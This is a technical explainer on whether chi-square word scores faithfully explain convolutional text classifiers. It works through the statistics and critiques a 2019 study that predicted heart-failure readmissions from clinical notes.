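# Chi-Square Word Scores as Explanations of Convolutional Text Classifiers

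## What is a convolutional text classifier, and what would explain it?

A text classifier is a program that assigns each text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, or "readmitted" or "not readmitted" for a hospital note. A convolutional text classifier (CNN) is a neural network that does this by sliding small filters over the words of a text, keeping each filter's strongest response and calculating a probability for every class from these responses. A chi-square score is an older, simpler measure that grows with the gap between a word's counts in two classes and the counts expected if word and class were unrelated. In *Predicting Heart Failure Readmission from Clinical Notes Using Deep Learning* (2019), Liu, Chen and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly used chi-square to score the words in the notes that their network had classified correctly,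 and offered the top words as an interpretation of its predictions.

The usual design comes from Yoon Kim's *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (2014). Kim called it a slight variant of a network that Ronan Collobert and colleagues published in 2011. Convolution itself came from computer vision. With a single layer of filters and little tuning, Kim's networks improved on the best earlier results in four of seven tasks, including sentiment analysis and question classification. Zhang and Wallace (2015) already treated the one-layer version as a standard baseline in *A Sensitivity Analysis of (and Practitioners' Guide to) Convolutional Neural Networks*.

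Text classification in 2026 mostly uses transformers, a later kind of neural network. Practitioners either fine-tune a pretrained transformer, training it further on labelled examples, or prompt a large language model. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) replaced the classifiers of 24 published papers with Jev, a commercial model that needs no training for the task. With a prompt alone, Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 of 46 test sets, but fine-tuning remained the most accurate option. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, Valdes Gonzalez (2026) found that smaller, fine-tuned models of the BERT family were competitive with prompted large language models, and often better, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost. In *LLMs or Naive Bayes?*, Sada, Mishin and colleagues (2026) compared a fine-tuned model with eight billion parameters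 to Naive Bayes, a decades-old method that here uses weighted counts of words and word pairs. On a four-topic news collection, the fine-tuned model reached 93.3 percent accuracy and Naive Bayes reached 89.1 percent. Neither of the last two comparisons includes a convolutional network, which is now largely a historical design, though one small enough to work through by hand.

### From words to a probability

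The network calculates with numbers, so each word is represented by a list of numbers called a word vector. Vectors learned from large bodies of text place words with similar uses close together, even when their meanings differ. Kim used vectors of 300 numbers each, which other researchers had trained on 100 billion words of Google News. In those vectors, the nearest neighbour of "bad" was "good". When Kim let the training on film reviews adjust the vectors too, the nearest neighbour became "terrible".

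A filter is a set of weights that covers a fixed number of neighbouring words. A run of *n* consecutive words is an n-gram, and the filter produces one number for every n-gram of its width. For a filter $\mathbf{w}$ that is $h$ words wide, the response at position $i$ is

$$c_i = f(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}_{i:i+h-1} + b).$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_{i:i+h-1}$ stands for the vectors of the $h$ words, joined end to end. The dot means multiplying each number by the weight in the same position and adding up the products. The bias $b$ is a constant added to the result, and $f$ is a simple function, commonly one that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

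Convolutional text classifiers use windows of several words because local word order affects meaning. *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing* (2015) gives the example "it was not good, it was actually quite bad". Swapping "good" and "bad" reverses the verdict but keeps the same words. A filter two words wide can respond differently to "not good" and "not bad". The phrase's position in the text matters much less for a task like this one.

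That is the reason for the next step, max pooling. Of all the responses that one filter gives along the text, the network keeps only the largest, $\hat c = \max_i c_i$. A text of ten words and a text of two thousand therefore both end up as the same short list, one number per filter. The final layer multiplies these numbers by a further set of weights to get a score $s_k$ for each class $k$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

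$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

The class with the highest probability is the predicted label.

Kim used 100 filters of each of three widths (three, four and five words), for a total of 300 filters and 360,000 weights. The Eli Lilly group used filters one, two and three words wide on vectors of 200 numbers. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them step by step to raise the probability of each training text's true label (the class recorded in the data). Nobody decides what a given filter should respond to. The result depends partly on chance. When Zhang and Wallace repeated the same training and testing on one set of film reviews, average accuracy ranged from 80.69 to 81.56 percent. An explanation of "the network" is therefore an explanation of one particular trained network, and the next run will produce a different one.

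### One sentence and two filters

A small example with invented values uses the sentence "the food was not good", two-number word vectors, and two filters. The vectors are (0, 0) for "the" and "was", (1, 0) for "food", (3, 0) for "good" and (0, 3) for "not".

Filter A is one word wide, with weights (1, 0) and no bias, so its response is the first number in each word's vector. Filter B is two words wide. It adds the second number in the first word's vector to the first number in the second word's vector, then adds its bias of −3. For "not good" that gives 3 + 3 − 3 = 3. For "the food" it gives 0 + 1 − 3 = −2, which becomes 0.

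| Filter | Responses along the sentence | Kept by max pooling |
|---|---|---|
| A | the 0, food 1, was 0, not 0, good 3 | 3 |
| B | the food 0, food was 0, was not 0, not good 3 | 3 |

Suppose the final layer calculates the positive score as A minus B and the negative score as B. The scores are then 0 and 3, and softmax gives the negative class a probability of $e^3/(e^0+e^3)$, or about 0.95. Without "not", filter B has no response above zero at any position, so the scores become 3 and 0 and the network predicts "positive" with a probability of about 0.95.

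Because max pooling keeps only the largest response of each filter, repeating "good" five times at the end of the sentence changes nothing. Replacing "food" with "soup" also changes nothing, as long as the new word does not produce a larger response than the ones already kept. Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, state the general rule that an n-gram that no filter keeps has no influence on the decision. A real network has hundreds of filters, and a word that does not produce the largest response in one may do so in another.

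### What counts as an explanation

A reader can follow the whole calculation when there are only two filters. A classifier with 360,000 weights is just as open to inspection, but a person would learn almost nothing from inspecting it. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, remark that printing all the weights would, strictly speaking, count as an explanation of the entire model, though a useless one for most purposes.

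People therefore look for a shorter explanation. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour that someone produces after training, without changing the model. The alternative is a model whose own workings are meant to serve as the explanation, such as a small decision tree, where you can trace the branches that led to the answer. Post-hoc methods cannot make the model less accurate, but the explanation is separate from the model, so somebody has to check that the two match.

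Explanations also differ in how much they cover. A local explanation covers one prediction, such as why the model classified a particular note as "readmitted". A global explanation covers the whole model. Most research on language uses local explanations. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 50 papers, 46 of which explained single predictions, although the survey concentrated on work that justifies predictions. Madsen and colleagues add a category in between, the class explanation, which summarises the model for one class only. A list of words that mark readmitted patients is a class explanation, if it explains the model at all.

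Attribution is a narrower term. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define it as splitting a single prediction into contributions from the separate features of the input, which in a text are usually its words. The negative score of the sentence about the food was 3. Deleting "not" lowers the score to 0, so "not" seems to have contributed 3. Deleting "good" instead also lowers it to 0, because filter B needs both words, so "good" seems to have contributed 3 as well. The other words contribute nothing, but the contributions still add up to 6, twice the score. A method that requires them to add up to the score, and treats the two words alike, has to give each of them 1.5. Both answers are valid under different conventions about what a contribution is, and Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of such assumptions.

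The direction of a word's contribution can also change. The word "good" supports the negative class in "the food was not good" but the positive class in "the food was good", where deleting it lowers the positive score from 3 to 1. A list with one entry per word for a whole collection of reviews cannot show this difference. It would presumably place "good" among the positive words, which may well be correct about the reviews as a whole but is wrong about how the word contributed in the first sentence.

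### Faithful or merely convincing

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish between faithfulness and plausibility, and an explanation can have either without the other. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the process that led to the model's prediction, while plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people.

Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a deliberately absurd system that highlights random content words in the input when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who use this system will make better decisions than people without it, because the sensible-looking highlights accompany correct predictions. Yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier works. Showing that an explanation helps its users, or that experts approve of it, is therefore no evidence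 that it is faithful. For the same reason, Jacovi and Goldberg want tests of faithfulness to exclude both human judgement and true labels. A method should be able to explain wrong predictions as well as right ones, and comparing its explanations with the true label biases the test towards what people think the model *ought* to do.

Whether an explanation needs to be faithful depends on its use. Someone who wants only a rough impression of a collection of texts can do without faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes a clinician who consults an explanation to find out whether a model's diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. This clinician needs a faithful explanation, because a list of respectable medical terms would be reassuring whatever evidence the model had used, and the more plausible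 the list, the less likely anyone is to look further.

Faithfulness is still hard to define. In a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg themselves called the requirement "vague and incomplete" and redefined it as accurately attributing causes to the model. They also don't expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful, since any summary loses information, so they would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model and kind of input.

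Even then the measurements can conflict. One common test, comprehensiveness, deletes the words in an explanation and measures how far the probability of the predicted class falls; a larger fall is better. Another, sufficiency, keeps only those words and measures the same fall, but a smaller one is better. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, and this happens in the toy network. Suppose one explanation of the negative prediction contains only "not", and another contains "not" and "good". Deleting "not" lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.95 to 0.05, while deleting both words leaves "the food was" and lowers it only to 0.27, so the shorter explanation does better on comprehensiveness. But the longer one does better on sufficiency, because "not good" alone still gives 0.95 and "not" alone gives 0.50. Anyone who calls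 an explanation faithful should therefore say what it is supposed to get right about the model.

The question is whether a list of words with high chi-square scores shows a reader which words the network uses, or only which words are associated with the classes. If a restaurant's customers mention the food mainly when they complain about it, the word "food" is associated with the negative class and could reach the top of a chi-square list. Yet in the worked sentence, which is one of those complaints, the network's prediction is the same with or without the word.

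## How is a word's chi-square score calculated, and when is it reliable?

The calculation starts with counting texts. Suppose we have 1,000 restaurant reviews, 600 positive and 400 negative, and 200 of the 1,000 contain the word "food". Each review belongs in one of four cells, depending on its class and whether it contains the word.

| | Positive | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "food" | A = 60 | B = 140 | 200 |
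| Does not contain "food" | C = 540 | D = 260 | 800 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | N = 1,000 |

If the word had nothing to do with the class, the 200 reviews that contain it would divide like the whole collection, with 120 positive and 80 negative. The 800 reviews without it would divide into 480 and 320. These are the expected counts, and for any cell you get the expected count by multiplying its row total by its column total and dividing by N. The chi-square score adds up the gaps between the observed counts $O$ and the expected counts $E$ over all four cells:

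$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(O-E)^2}{E}.$$

Each observed count here is 60 above or below the expected one, so the squared gap is always 3,600. Dividing by the four expected counts gives 30 + 45 + 7.5 + 11.25 = 93.75. For a table with two rows and two columns, a shortcut leads to the same result without the expected counts:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{N(AD-BC)^2}{(A+B)(C+D)(A+C)(B+D)} = \frac{1000\,(60\cdot 260-140\cdot 540)^2}{200\cdot 800\cdot 600\cdot 400} = 93.75.$$

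A score of 93.75 is far higher than chance alone would usually produce. When a word and a class are unrelated, the score exceeds 3.84 in about one in 20 collections and 10.83 in about one in 1,000. So "food" and the negative class are almost certainly related in these reviews. But the score also grows with the size of the collection. The same proportions would give 9.4 in 100 reviews and 937.5 in 10,000. Cramér's V, a related measure, removes this effect by dividing the score by N and taking the square root, which gives 0.31 in all three cases.

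A word can have a high chi-square score even if it is only weakly related to the class. Stanford NLP's *χ2 Feature selection*, a section of the information retrieval textbook by Manning, Raghavan and Schütze, gives the example of the word "export" and the class "poultry" in a collection of about 800,000 documents. If the two were unrelated, 6.6 poultry documents would be expected to contain the word. In fact 49 do, which gives a score of about 284. But 27,701 documents contain "export", and fewer than one in 500 of them is about poultry, so the word is a poor guide to the class even though the two are certainly related.

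### A score without a direction

A word's chi-square score doesn't show which class the word favors, because squaring the gaps removes their sign. Suppose that "delicious" also occurs in 200 of the invented reviews, 180 positive and 20 negative. Its counts are again 60 away from the expected ones, so it also scores 93.75. A list sorted by chi-square would put "food" and "delicious" side by side, though they point to opposite classes. Anyone who publishes such a list has to add the direction, which is given by the sign of $AD-BC$ before squaring.

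A high score can be badly misleading when the word is less common in the category than outside it. Himmel, Reincke and Michelmann (2009), in *Text Mining and Natural Language Processing Approaches for Automatic Categorization*, studied 988 requests to a German website where medical experts answer questions about involuntary childlessness. They sorted the requests by hand into 38 overlapping categories and used a signed version of Cramér's V to measure how strongly each of 4,109 groups of words was associated with each category. Nearly all of the 50 words most strongly associated with the largest category, "general information" (533 requests), had a negative sign, meaning they were rarer in that category. "Injection", for example, occurred in 3 percent of the requests for general information and 15 percent of the others.

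Without the signs, a reader would take "injection", "pill" and "prescribe" for typical vocabulary of general questions. Himmel and colleagues thought the result made good sense, because these requests are distinguished by their lack of technical terms. The top words in nearly all the other categories had a positive sign, so a reader used to those lists would have had no reason to read this one differently.

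For this reason, Zheng, Wu and Srihari call chi-square a two-sided measure in *Feature Selection for Text Categorization on Imbalanced Data*. One-sided measures, such as the odds ratio, pick out only the words that indicate membership of a class.

### Choosing words before training

The missing sign did little harm in feature selection, chi-square's original use in text classification, because a word that signals the absence of a class is as useful to a classifier as one that signals its presence. Many older classifiers treat every word in the vocabulary as a separate feature, and most of those features are useless for any given task. Practitioners therefore scored all the words against the true labels, kept the best few hundred or few thousand, and then trained the classifier on those. These scores were computed before any model existed, so they could only describe the texts and their labels.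 The Eli Lilly group instead scored words after training.

*A Comparative Study on Feature Selection in Text Categorization* (Yang and Pedersen, 1997) compared five ways of choosing which words a classifier should use, and found chi-square and information gain, a measure from information theory, the most effective. Using information gain to discard up to 98 percent of the distinct words in a collection of Reuters news made a simple classifier slightly more accurate. Keeping the words that occur in the most documents worked about as well, and a word's document frequency correlated strongly with its chi-square score.

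One reason for this lies in the formula. Take a word that occurs in $m$ texts, all of them in a class that makes up a share $q$ of the collection. No word with the same number of texts can be more closely tied to that class, and its score is

$$\chi^2 = m\cdot\frac{1-q}{q}\cdot\frac{N}{N-m}.$$

With two classes of equal size and a large collection, the maximum score for a word that occurs in $m$ reviews is only a little more than $m$. A word that occurs in five reviews cannot score much above 5, even if all five are negative. The top of the list will therefore consist of fairly common words, and if a classifier relied on many rare but informative words, hardly any of them might appear there.

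Stanford NLP's textbook section *Assessing χ2 as a feature selection method* (2008) also warns against reading the scores as significance tests, calling the procedure "problematic" from a statistical point of view. For a two-by-two table, statisticians recommend the Yates correction, which subtracts 0.5 from every gap before squaring it. The correction would lower the score of "food" only from 93.75 to 92.2, but it matters more when the counts are small. The larger problem is the number of tests. Someone who tests a thousand unrelated words at the 5 percent level should expect about 50 false alarms. Himmel and colleagues had 4,109 groups of words and 38 categories, which makes 156,142 tests. Even at the 1 percent level, about 1,560 would be significant if no word were related to any category.

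Manning and his co-authors don't consider this a serious problem as long as people use the scores only to rank words, since a few unnecessary words in the feature set rarely matter. That is reasonable for feature selection, but it is less reassuring when someone reads the top 20 words to find out what a model has learned. That reader will look at every word and may well invent an explanation for one that is there by chance. The ranking also has problems, starting with the choice of what to count.

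### Counting texts or counting words

The table for "food" counts documents, so a review that mentions food nine times counts once. Linguists who compare large collections of text usually count tokens instead, which means counting every occurrence of the word. The top row of their table holds the number of times the word occurs in each class, and the bottom row holds the number of occurrences of all other words.

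Scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, calculates chi-square scores with its *chi2* function, which accepts both yes/no values and term counts, according to its documentation. The documentation's example has six samples in three classes. The first feature has the values 1 and 0 in one class, 5 and 6 in another, and 1 and 0 in the third. The class totals are 1, 11 and 1, against an expected 4.33 each, which gives a score of about 15.4 and matches the documented result. With yes/no values, the totals would be 1, 2 and 1, and the score would be 0.5. A paper that reports only that its scores came from scikit-learn therefore omits an important detail, which is whether it used yes/no values or term counts.

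Ethen (2017) reproduced the function step by step on four very short texts. The word "please" scored highest, at 6, because one of the texts contains it twice. With document counts it would have scored 3, the same as "he" and "will".

Ethen's steps also show that the function compares observed and expected counts only for texts that contain the word, ignoring the bottom row of the table. The score for "food" is therefore 30 + 45 = 75. On yes/no data with two classes, the result always equals the textbook score multiplied by the share of texts that lack the word, which is 0.8 here. A rare word loses almost nothing, while a word that occurs in nine texts out of ten loses nine tenths of its score. Two people can therefore calculate "chi-square" from the same document counts and get different rankings.

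Text length also affects the score. Suppose that a collection has 500 positive reviews of 100 words each and 500 negative reviews of 200 words each, and that a certain word appears on average once per hundred words in both groups. The linguists' table compares 500 occurrences in 50,000 words with 1,000 in 100,000, so the score is zero. With document counts, the score rises because a longer review is more likely to contain the word. If the occurrences are scattered at random, the word will appear in about 317 positive and 433 negative reviews, for a score of about 72. With token counts, scikit-learn's function calculates an expected count of 750 for each class, because the two classes have the same number of texts, and the score is about 167.

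Both higher scores would pass any test of significance, and both arise solely because unhappy customers write more. Of the three calculations, only the linguists' table corrects for length, though it has a serious weakness of its own.

### Words that come in clusters

The linguists' table treats every word in a text as an independent observation. But a story that mentions a character called Matilda once will probably mention her again. Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues (2016), in *Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora*, counted this name in 409 works of fiction from the British National Corpus, a large sample of British English. Male authors used it 408 times and female authors 169 times, although the women's texts contain more words in total. The chi-square score of these counts is about 140, so "Matilda" would seem typical of male writers.

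All 408 uses by men come from a single text. The 169 uses by women come from four texts, and one of those has 155 of them. Counted by document, the word appears in one of 203 texts by men and four of 206 by women. The chi-square score falls to 1.8, and the small remaining difference associates the word with women.

In *Language is never, ever, ever, random*, Kilgarriff (2005) showed how general the problem is by randomly dividing 820 long texts from the same corpus into two halves, which could differ only by chance. If individual words had also been distributed at random, a word would have contributed 0.5 per cell to the chi-square sum on average. The average was 18.8 for the ten most common words and 1.15 even for the rarest group. Most of the common words differed "significantly" between the two halves.

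Kilgarriff concluded that significance tests are rarely useful for comparing large collections. People don't choose words at random, so the test's assumption of randomness is false, and a large enough sample will always show this. He compares this to asking whether supermarket customers who buy cat food are more likely to buy shoe polish. A thousand shopping trips will show no link, but a billion probably will, because some trivial influence, such as the weather or the day of the week, is bound to affect both purchases.

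Because words in a text are not independent, Lijffijt and colleagues treat the text as the unit of observation. To check this approach, they randomly assigned 200 texts to each of two groups, 500 times, using the first 2,000 words of each text. They then tested each of 3,302 words that occurred at least 50 times. A test works properly if it reports a difference at the 5 percent level in about 5 percent of the random divisions, at the 1 percent level in about 1 percent, and so on. The chi-square test failed this check for 57.6 percent of the words, including very common and evenly spread ones. Three tests that compare a word's frequency from text to text failed for only 3.6 to 4.8 percent, all of them infrequent and unevenly spread words. Two of these three tests also failed for nearly half of the words that occurred between 20 and 50 times. The third, which repeatedly draws random samples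 of whole texts, did best.

Kilgarriff's random halves differed so much because he counted words, so counting texts instead answers much of his objection. His point about cat food still holds, because with enough data a real but trivial difference will be significant under any test.

For a list of top words, the most important finding is that the size of the chi-square test's error depends on how each word is spread over the texts. A stricter threshold would not fix this, and some words move up the ranking while others move down. Using the scores only for ranking, as the textbook advises, therefore does not avoid this error when the scores come from token counts. Document counts largely avoid it, provided that the texts are independent of one another, but they count a review that complains about the food in every sentence the same as one that mentions it in passing. In *Assessing keyness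 using permutation tests*, Mildenberger (2023) found that comparisons of word frequencies still routinely ignore the uneven spread of words.

### Rare words

The problem in Kilgarriff's experiment is worst for common words. Twelve years earlier, Ted Dunning's *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence* (1993) had raised a separate objection about rare words. The usual chi-square thresholds, such as 10.83, rely on an approximation that works only when the expected counts are large enough, and a common rule of thumb is at least five. Dunning pointed out that most of the vocabulary in a text is too rare for this. He searched about 32,000 words of financial text from a Swiss bank for pairs of neighbouring words that occur together more often than chance would suggest. Of 2,693 pairs, 2,682 were too rare for the chi-square test, and the remaining eleven all contained "the".

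The ranking was no better. Pairs that occurred only once filled most of the top places, including a misspelling, "sees posibilities", with a score of 31,777. "Mineral water", which occurred ten times, scored 24,442. Dunning proposed the log-likelihood ratio instead. It compares how probable the counts are if the word has the same frequency in both groups with how probable they are if each group has its own frequency. In terms of the same observed and expected counts, it comes to

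$$G^2 = 2\sum O \ln\frac{O}{E},$$

where an empty cell contributes nothing. "Mineral water" now scores 167, and the misspelled pair about 23. When the counts are large, the two measures nearly agree. The word "food" gets 92.7 in place of 93.75.

Chi-square can overrate rare words when a class is small. Only 16 of the requests about childlessness belonged to the category "oviduct". The word "scar" occurred in a single request, which was one of those 16, and this alone gives it a chi-square score of about 61. "X-chromosome", the top word for "general information", occurred in 213 requests but scores only about 49 for that category. With Dunning's log-likelihood ratio, "scar" falls to about 8 and "X-chromosome" stays at 49. In a collection with two equal classes, a word that occurs in one text has a chi-square score of about 1 and will not rank near the top, so Dunning's correction makes little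 difference.

The log-likelihood ratio doesn't correct for clustering either. It failed the check with random groups for 65 percent of the words, slightly more than chi-square did.

### Log-odds with a margin of error

Political scientists needed a measure that shows which side a word belongs to. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin’ Words*, wanted to find the words that separate Democrats from Republicans in speeches in the US Senate. Their method starts with the odds of a word in each group, meaning the number of times that speakers use it divided by the number of times that they use any other word. It then takes the difference between the logarithms of the two odds:

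$$\delta_w = \ln\frac{y_1+\alpha_w}{n_1+\alpha_0-y_1-\alpha_w} - \ln\frac{y_2+\alpha_w}{n_2+\alpha_0-y_2-\alpha_w}.$$

Here $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the word's token counts in the two groups, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the total numbers of words. The constant $\alpha_w$ is a small imaginary count that the researcher adds to both groups before looking at the data, and $\alpha_0$ is the sum of these constants over the whole vocabulary. Researchers often make $\alpha_w$ proportional to the word's frequency in a larger body of text. The added counts pull the estimate for a rare word towards "no difference" and keep the score finite when one group never uses the word.

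The last step divides the difference by its approximate margin of error:

$$z_w = \frac{\delta_w}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{y_1+\alpha_w}+\dfrac{1}{y_2+\alpha_w}}}.$$

A positive $z$ means the word is typical of the first group, and a negative $z$ means it is typical of the second. topica's *Distinguishing words*, the documentation of a software library that includes the method, treats values beyond 1.96 in either direction as roughly significant at the 95 percent level. Suppose two groups have the same total number of words and $\alpha_w$ is 0.5. A word that occurs three times in the first group and never in the second gets a $z$ of only about 1.3, despite the extreme ratio. A word that occurs 300 times in the first group and 200 times in the second gets about 4.4.

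The method adds the sign that chi-square lacks, keeps rare words from scoring too high and adjusts for text length. But its margin of error still assumes that every occurrence of a word is independent. For "Matilda", with 408 uses by men and 169 by women, $z$ is about 11, so the name again looks like a strong mark of male authorship. The same formula works on document counts if $n_1$ and $n_2$ stand for the number of texts. The name appears in one of 203 texts by men and four of 206 by women. With an imaginary count of 0.5 for texts with the name and 0.5 for texts without it, $z$ is about −1.2, a difference that chance could easily produce.

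## How were the scores used to explain a hospital readmission model?

Patients with heart failure often return to hospital, and hospitals with high readmission rates can face financial penalties. In a paper presented at the 2019 BIBM conference on bioinformatics and biomedicine, Liu and colleagues tried to predict these readmissions from discharge summaries, the reports doctors write at the end of a hospital stay. Most earlier models needed a large set of clinical variables that somebody had to choose and prepare, whereas a convolutional network could use the text almost unchanged. But nobody could see why the network predicted that a particular patient would return, and the chi-square scores were meant to help explain this.

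### The notes, the labels and the results

The discharge summaries come from MIMIC-III, a freely available database of intensive care patients that covers over 58,000 hospital admissions between 2001 and 2012. Liu and colleagues selected all 14,040 admissions with one of 25 diagnosis codes for heart failure and kept the 13,746 that had a discharge summary. If an admission had several, they took the longest. A typical summary covers the patient's history, examination and laboratory results, the course of the stay, and the medications and instructions for home.

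There were two prediction tasks. For general readmission, an admission is positive if the patient came back at any later time, which happened after 3,543 admissions. For 30-day readmission, the patient had to come back within 30 days, which happened after 962. All other admissions are negative. In the 30-day task, about one in five negative admissions belongs to a patient who came back after more than 30 days. Liu and colleagues mention no exception for patients who died in hospital, who would count as negative because they never came back.

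For each task, they randomly picked as many negative admissions as there were positive ones, for totals of 7,086 and 1,924 summaries. They set aside 10 percent for the final test and used tenfold cross-validation on the rest, training ten times on nine tenths of that data and checking each result on the remaining tenth.

The network follows Kim's design. Its word vectors came from biomedical articles in the PubMed collections, and words without one started with random values. Liu and colleagues removed numbers and stop words (very common words such as "the") but otherwise used the whole summary. They do not report how many filters the network had.

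The comparison model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Its input was a TF-IDF value for each word, which is the word's frequency in the text, reduced if many other texts also contain the word. In the results below, precision is the share of predicted readmissions that happened, recall is the share of actual readmissions that the model predicted, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

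| Task | Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General readmission | CNN | 0.759 | 0.754 | 0.756 | 75.70% |
| General readmission | Random forest | 0.720 | 0.633 | 0.674 | 69.35% |
| 30-day readmission | CNN | 0.698 | 0.771 | 0.733 | 71.88% |
| 30-day readmission | Random forest | 0.690 | 0.625 | 0.656 | 67.19% |

The network did better than the random forest on both tasks. In the 30-day task, it classified 138 of about 192 test summaries correctly, and the random forest classified 129. The published rates imply that the network found 14 more of the readmissions but recognised five fewer of the non-readmissions. With so few summaries, testing on a different random tenth of the data could have erased the lead of nine. The lead in the general task is more reliable, since the network classified 536 of about 708 summaries correctly and the random forest 491.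 Liu and colleagues attribute the advantage to the network's use of context. They may be right, but the network also had word vectors trained on the medical literature, which the random forest lacked.

The precision of 0.698 was measured on balanced classes and would be much lower in a hospital. Only 7 percent of the heart-failure admissions with a summary led to a readmission within 30 days. Suppose the network still flagged 77 percent of these admissions and a third of the others. Out of 1,000 admissions, it would flag about 54 correctly and 310 incorrectly, so its precision would fall to about 0.15.

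### From correct predictions to a list of words

Liu and colleagues compared the model's predicted label for each summary with the true label and kept only the summaries where the two agreed (the correct subset). They then calculated a chi-square score for each word in these summaries, without using any weights, filter responses or probabilities from the network. They ranked the words by score and presented the top 20 for each task as the key features.

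The published figures show that the summaries came from the test data, although the paper does not state this. The word tables cover 267 positive and 269 negative summaries for general readmission, and 74 and 64 for 30-day readmission. The general readmission groups total 536 correctly classified summaries, which is 75.7 percent of 708 (about a tenth of 7,086) and matches the accuracy on the test set. The 30-day groups total 138, which is 71.88 percent of 192 and also matches the reported accuracy. The recall matches too, because 74 out of 96 readmissions is 0.771.

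The two lists therefore rest on 536 and 138 test summaries. The calculation leaves out about 172 errors in the first task and 54 in the second, roughly a quarter of each test set. The 54 errors were 32 false alarms and 22 missed readmissions. The list doesn't help a doctor understand why the network raised one of those false alarms, because it was calculated without that summary.

### The words and their clinical reading

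The table below gives the number of mentions for 18 of the 32 different words in the two lists. A dash means the word is not in the top 20 for that task. "Rare" replaces the original label "non-top2000", which presumably means the word was not among the 2,000 most frequent in that group.

| Word | General: readmitted | General: not readmitted | 30-day: readmitted | 30-day: not readmitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
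| postoperative | 27 | 366 | rare | 79 |
| catheterization | 112 | 368 | 25 | 89 |
| coronary | 315 | 663 | 74 | 141 |
| patient | 3,028 | 4,336 | 767 | 952 |
| job | 48 | 252 | 12 | 44 |
| sig (directions for use) | 3,400 | 1,582 | 958 | 407 |
| bipap (breathing support) | 199 | 19 | 41 | rare |
| torsemide (a diuretic) | 97 | rare | 45 | rare |
| daily | 3,941 | 1,326 | – | – |
| tablet | 5,580 | 2,620 | – | – |
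| mg | 7,042 | 3,639 | – | – |
| hd | 335 | 53 | – | – |
| esrd (end-stage renal disease) | 140 | rare | – | – |
| parking | 135 | rare | – | – |
| ml | – | – | 339 | 76 |
| pneumonia | – | – | 161 | 34 |
| prednisone | – | – | 87 | 12 |
| subdural | – | – | rare | 25 |

Liu and colleagues found more mentions of medication, breathing support and kidney failure in the summaries of patients who returned. In the 30-day task, they also point to pneumonia and bacterial infections. The summaries of patients who did not return contain more words about operations and heart procedures, such as "postoperative", "catheterization" and "balloon". They conclude that terms for severe illness or intensive care are associated with a higher likelihood of readmission, and terms for procedures on potentially reversible conditions with a lower one. They think the method could help physicians assess a patient's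 risk.

This interpretation is medically plausible as a whole, but some of the readings of individual words are doubtful. The paper reads "hd" as "hospital day" and takes it as a sign of more activity during the stay. Doctors also use HD for haemodialysis, a standard treatment for kidney failure, which appears in the same list under the abbreviation "esrd". The paper also takes "campus", "parking" and "garage" as signs of more activity during the stay, but they sound more like directions to an appointment. It does not comment on "patient" or "job", although they appear in both lists.

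The medication words are hardly separate findings. An ordinary prescription such as "furosemide 40 mg tablet, sig: one tablet PO daily" (an invented example, where "PO" means "by mouth") contains five of the top 20 words for general readmission. All five may reflect the single fact that patients who returned had gone home with longer medication lists. If the negative group includes patients who died, some of its summaries may have no list of medications for home.

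In the smaller 30-day lists, a few patients can put a word near the top. "Subdural", which usually refers to bleeding around the brain, occurs 25 times in the 64 negative summaries. Two or three patients could account for all 25 mentions, much as a single text accounted for every use of "Matilda" by male authors. The tables give only the total number of mentions, so readers can't check how many summaries contain each word. The summaries also may not be independent, because Liu and colleagues split the data by admission and do not mention keeping one patient's admissions together, so the same person may appear several times.

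Eight words appear in both top-20 lists, and each points in the same direction in both. This is some evidence of stability, but not independent confirmation, because every positive admission in the 30-day task is also positive in the general task.

### Recalculating the scores

The word tables contain no chi-square scores, and Liu and colleagues do not state whether they counted the summaries that contain a word or every occurrence of it. They describe the four numbers in the formula as "the count of yes vs no over positive and negative samples", which suggests that they counted summaries with and without the word. But "patient" is among the top 20 words, and it occurs on average 11 times in a positive summary and 16 times in a negative one. Nearly every summary must contain it, so counting summaries would give it a score close to zero, too low for the top 20.

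Suppose instead that they used the token counts in their tables. "Tablet" occurs 8,200 times in all. If the expected counts follow the number of texts, as in scikit-learn's function, then 4,084.7 of these occurrences should be in the 267 positive summaries and 4,115.3 in the 269 negative ones. The observed counts differ from these by 1,495.3, so the score is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{1495.3^2}{4084.7}+\frac{1495.3^2}{4115.3}\approx 1{,}091.$$

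The same steps give "postoperative" a score of about 290, so "tablet" appears to be by far the stronger word.

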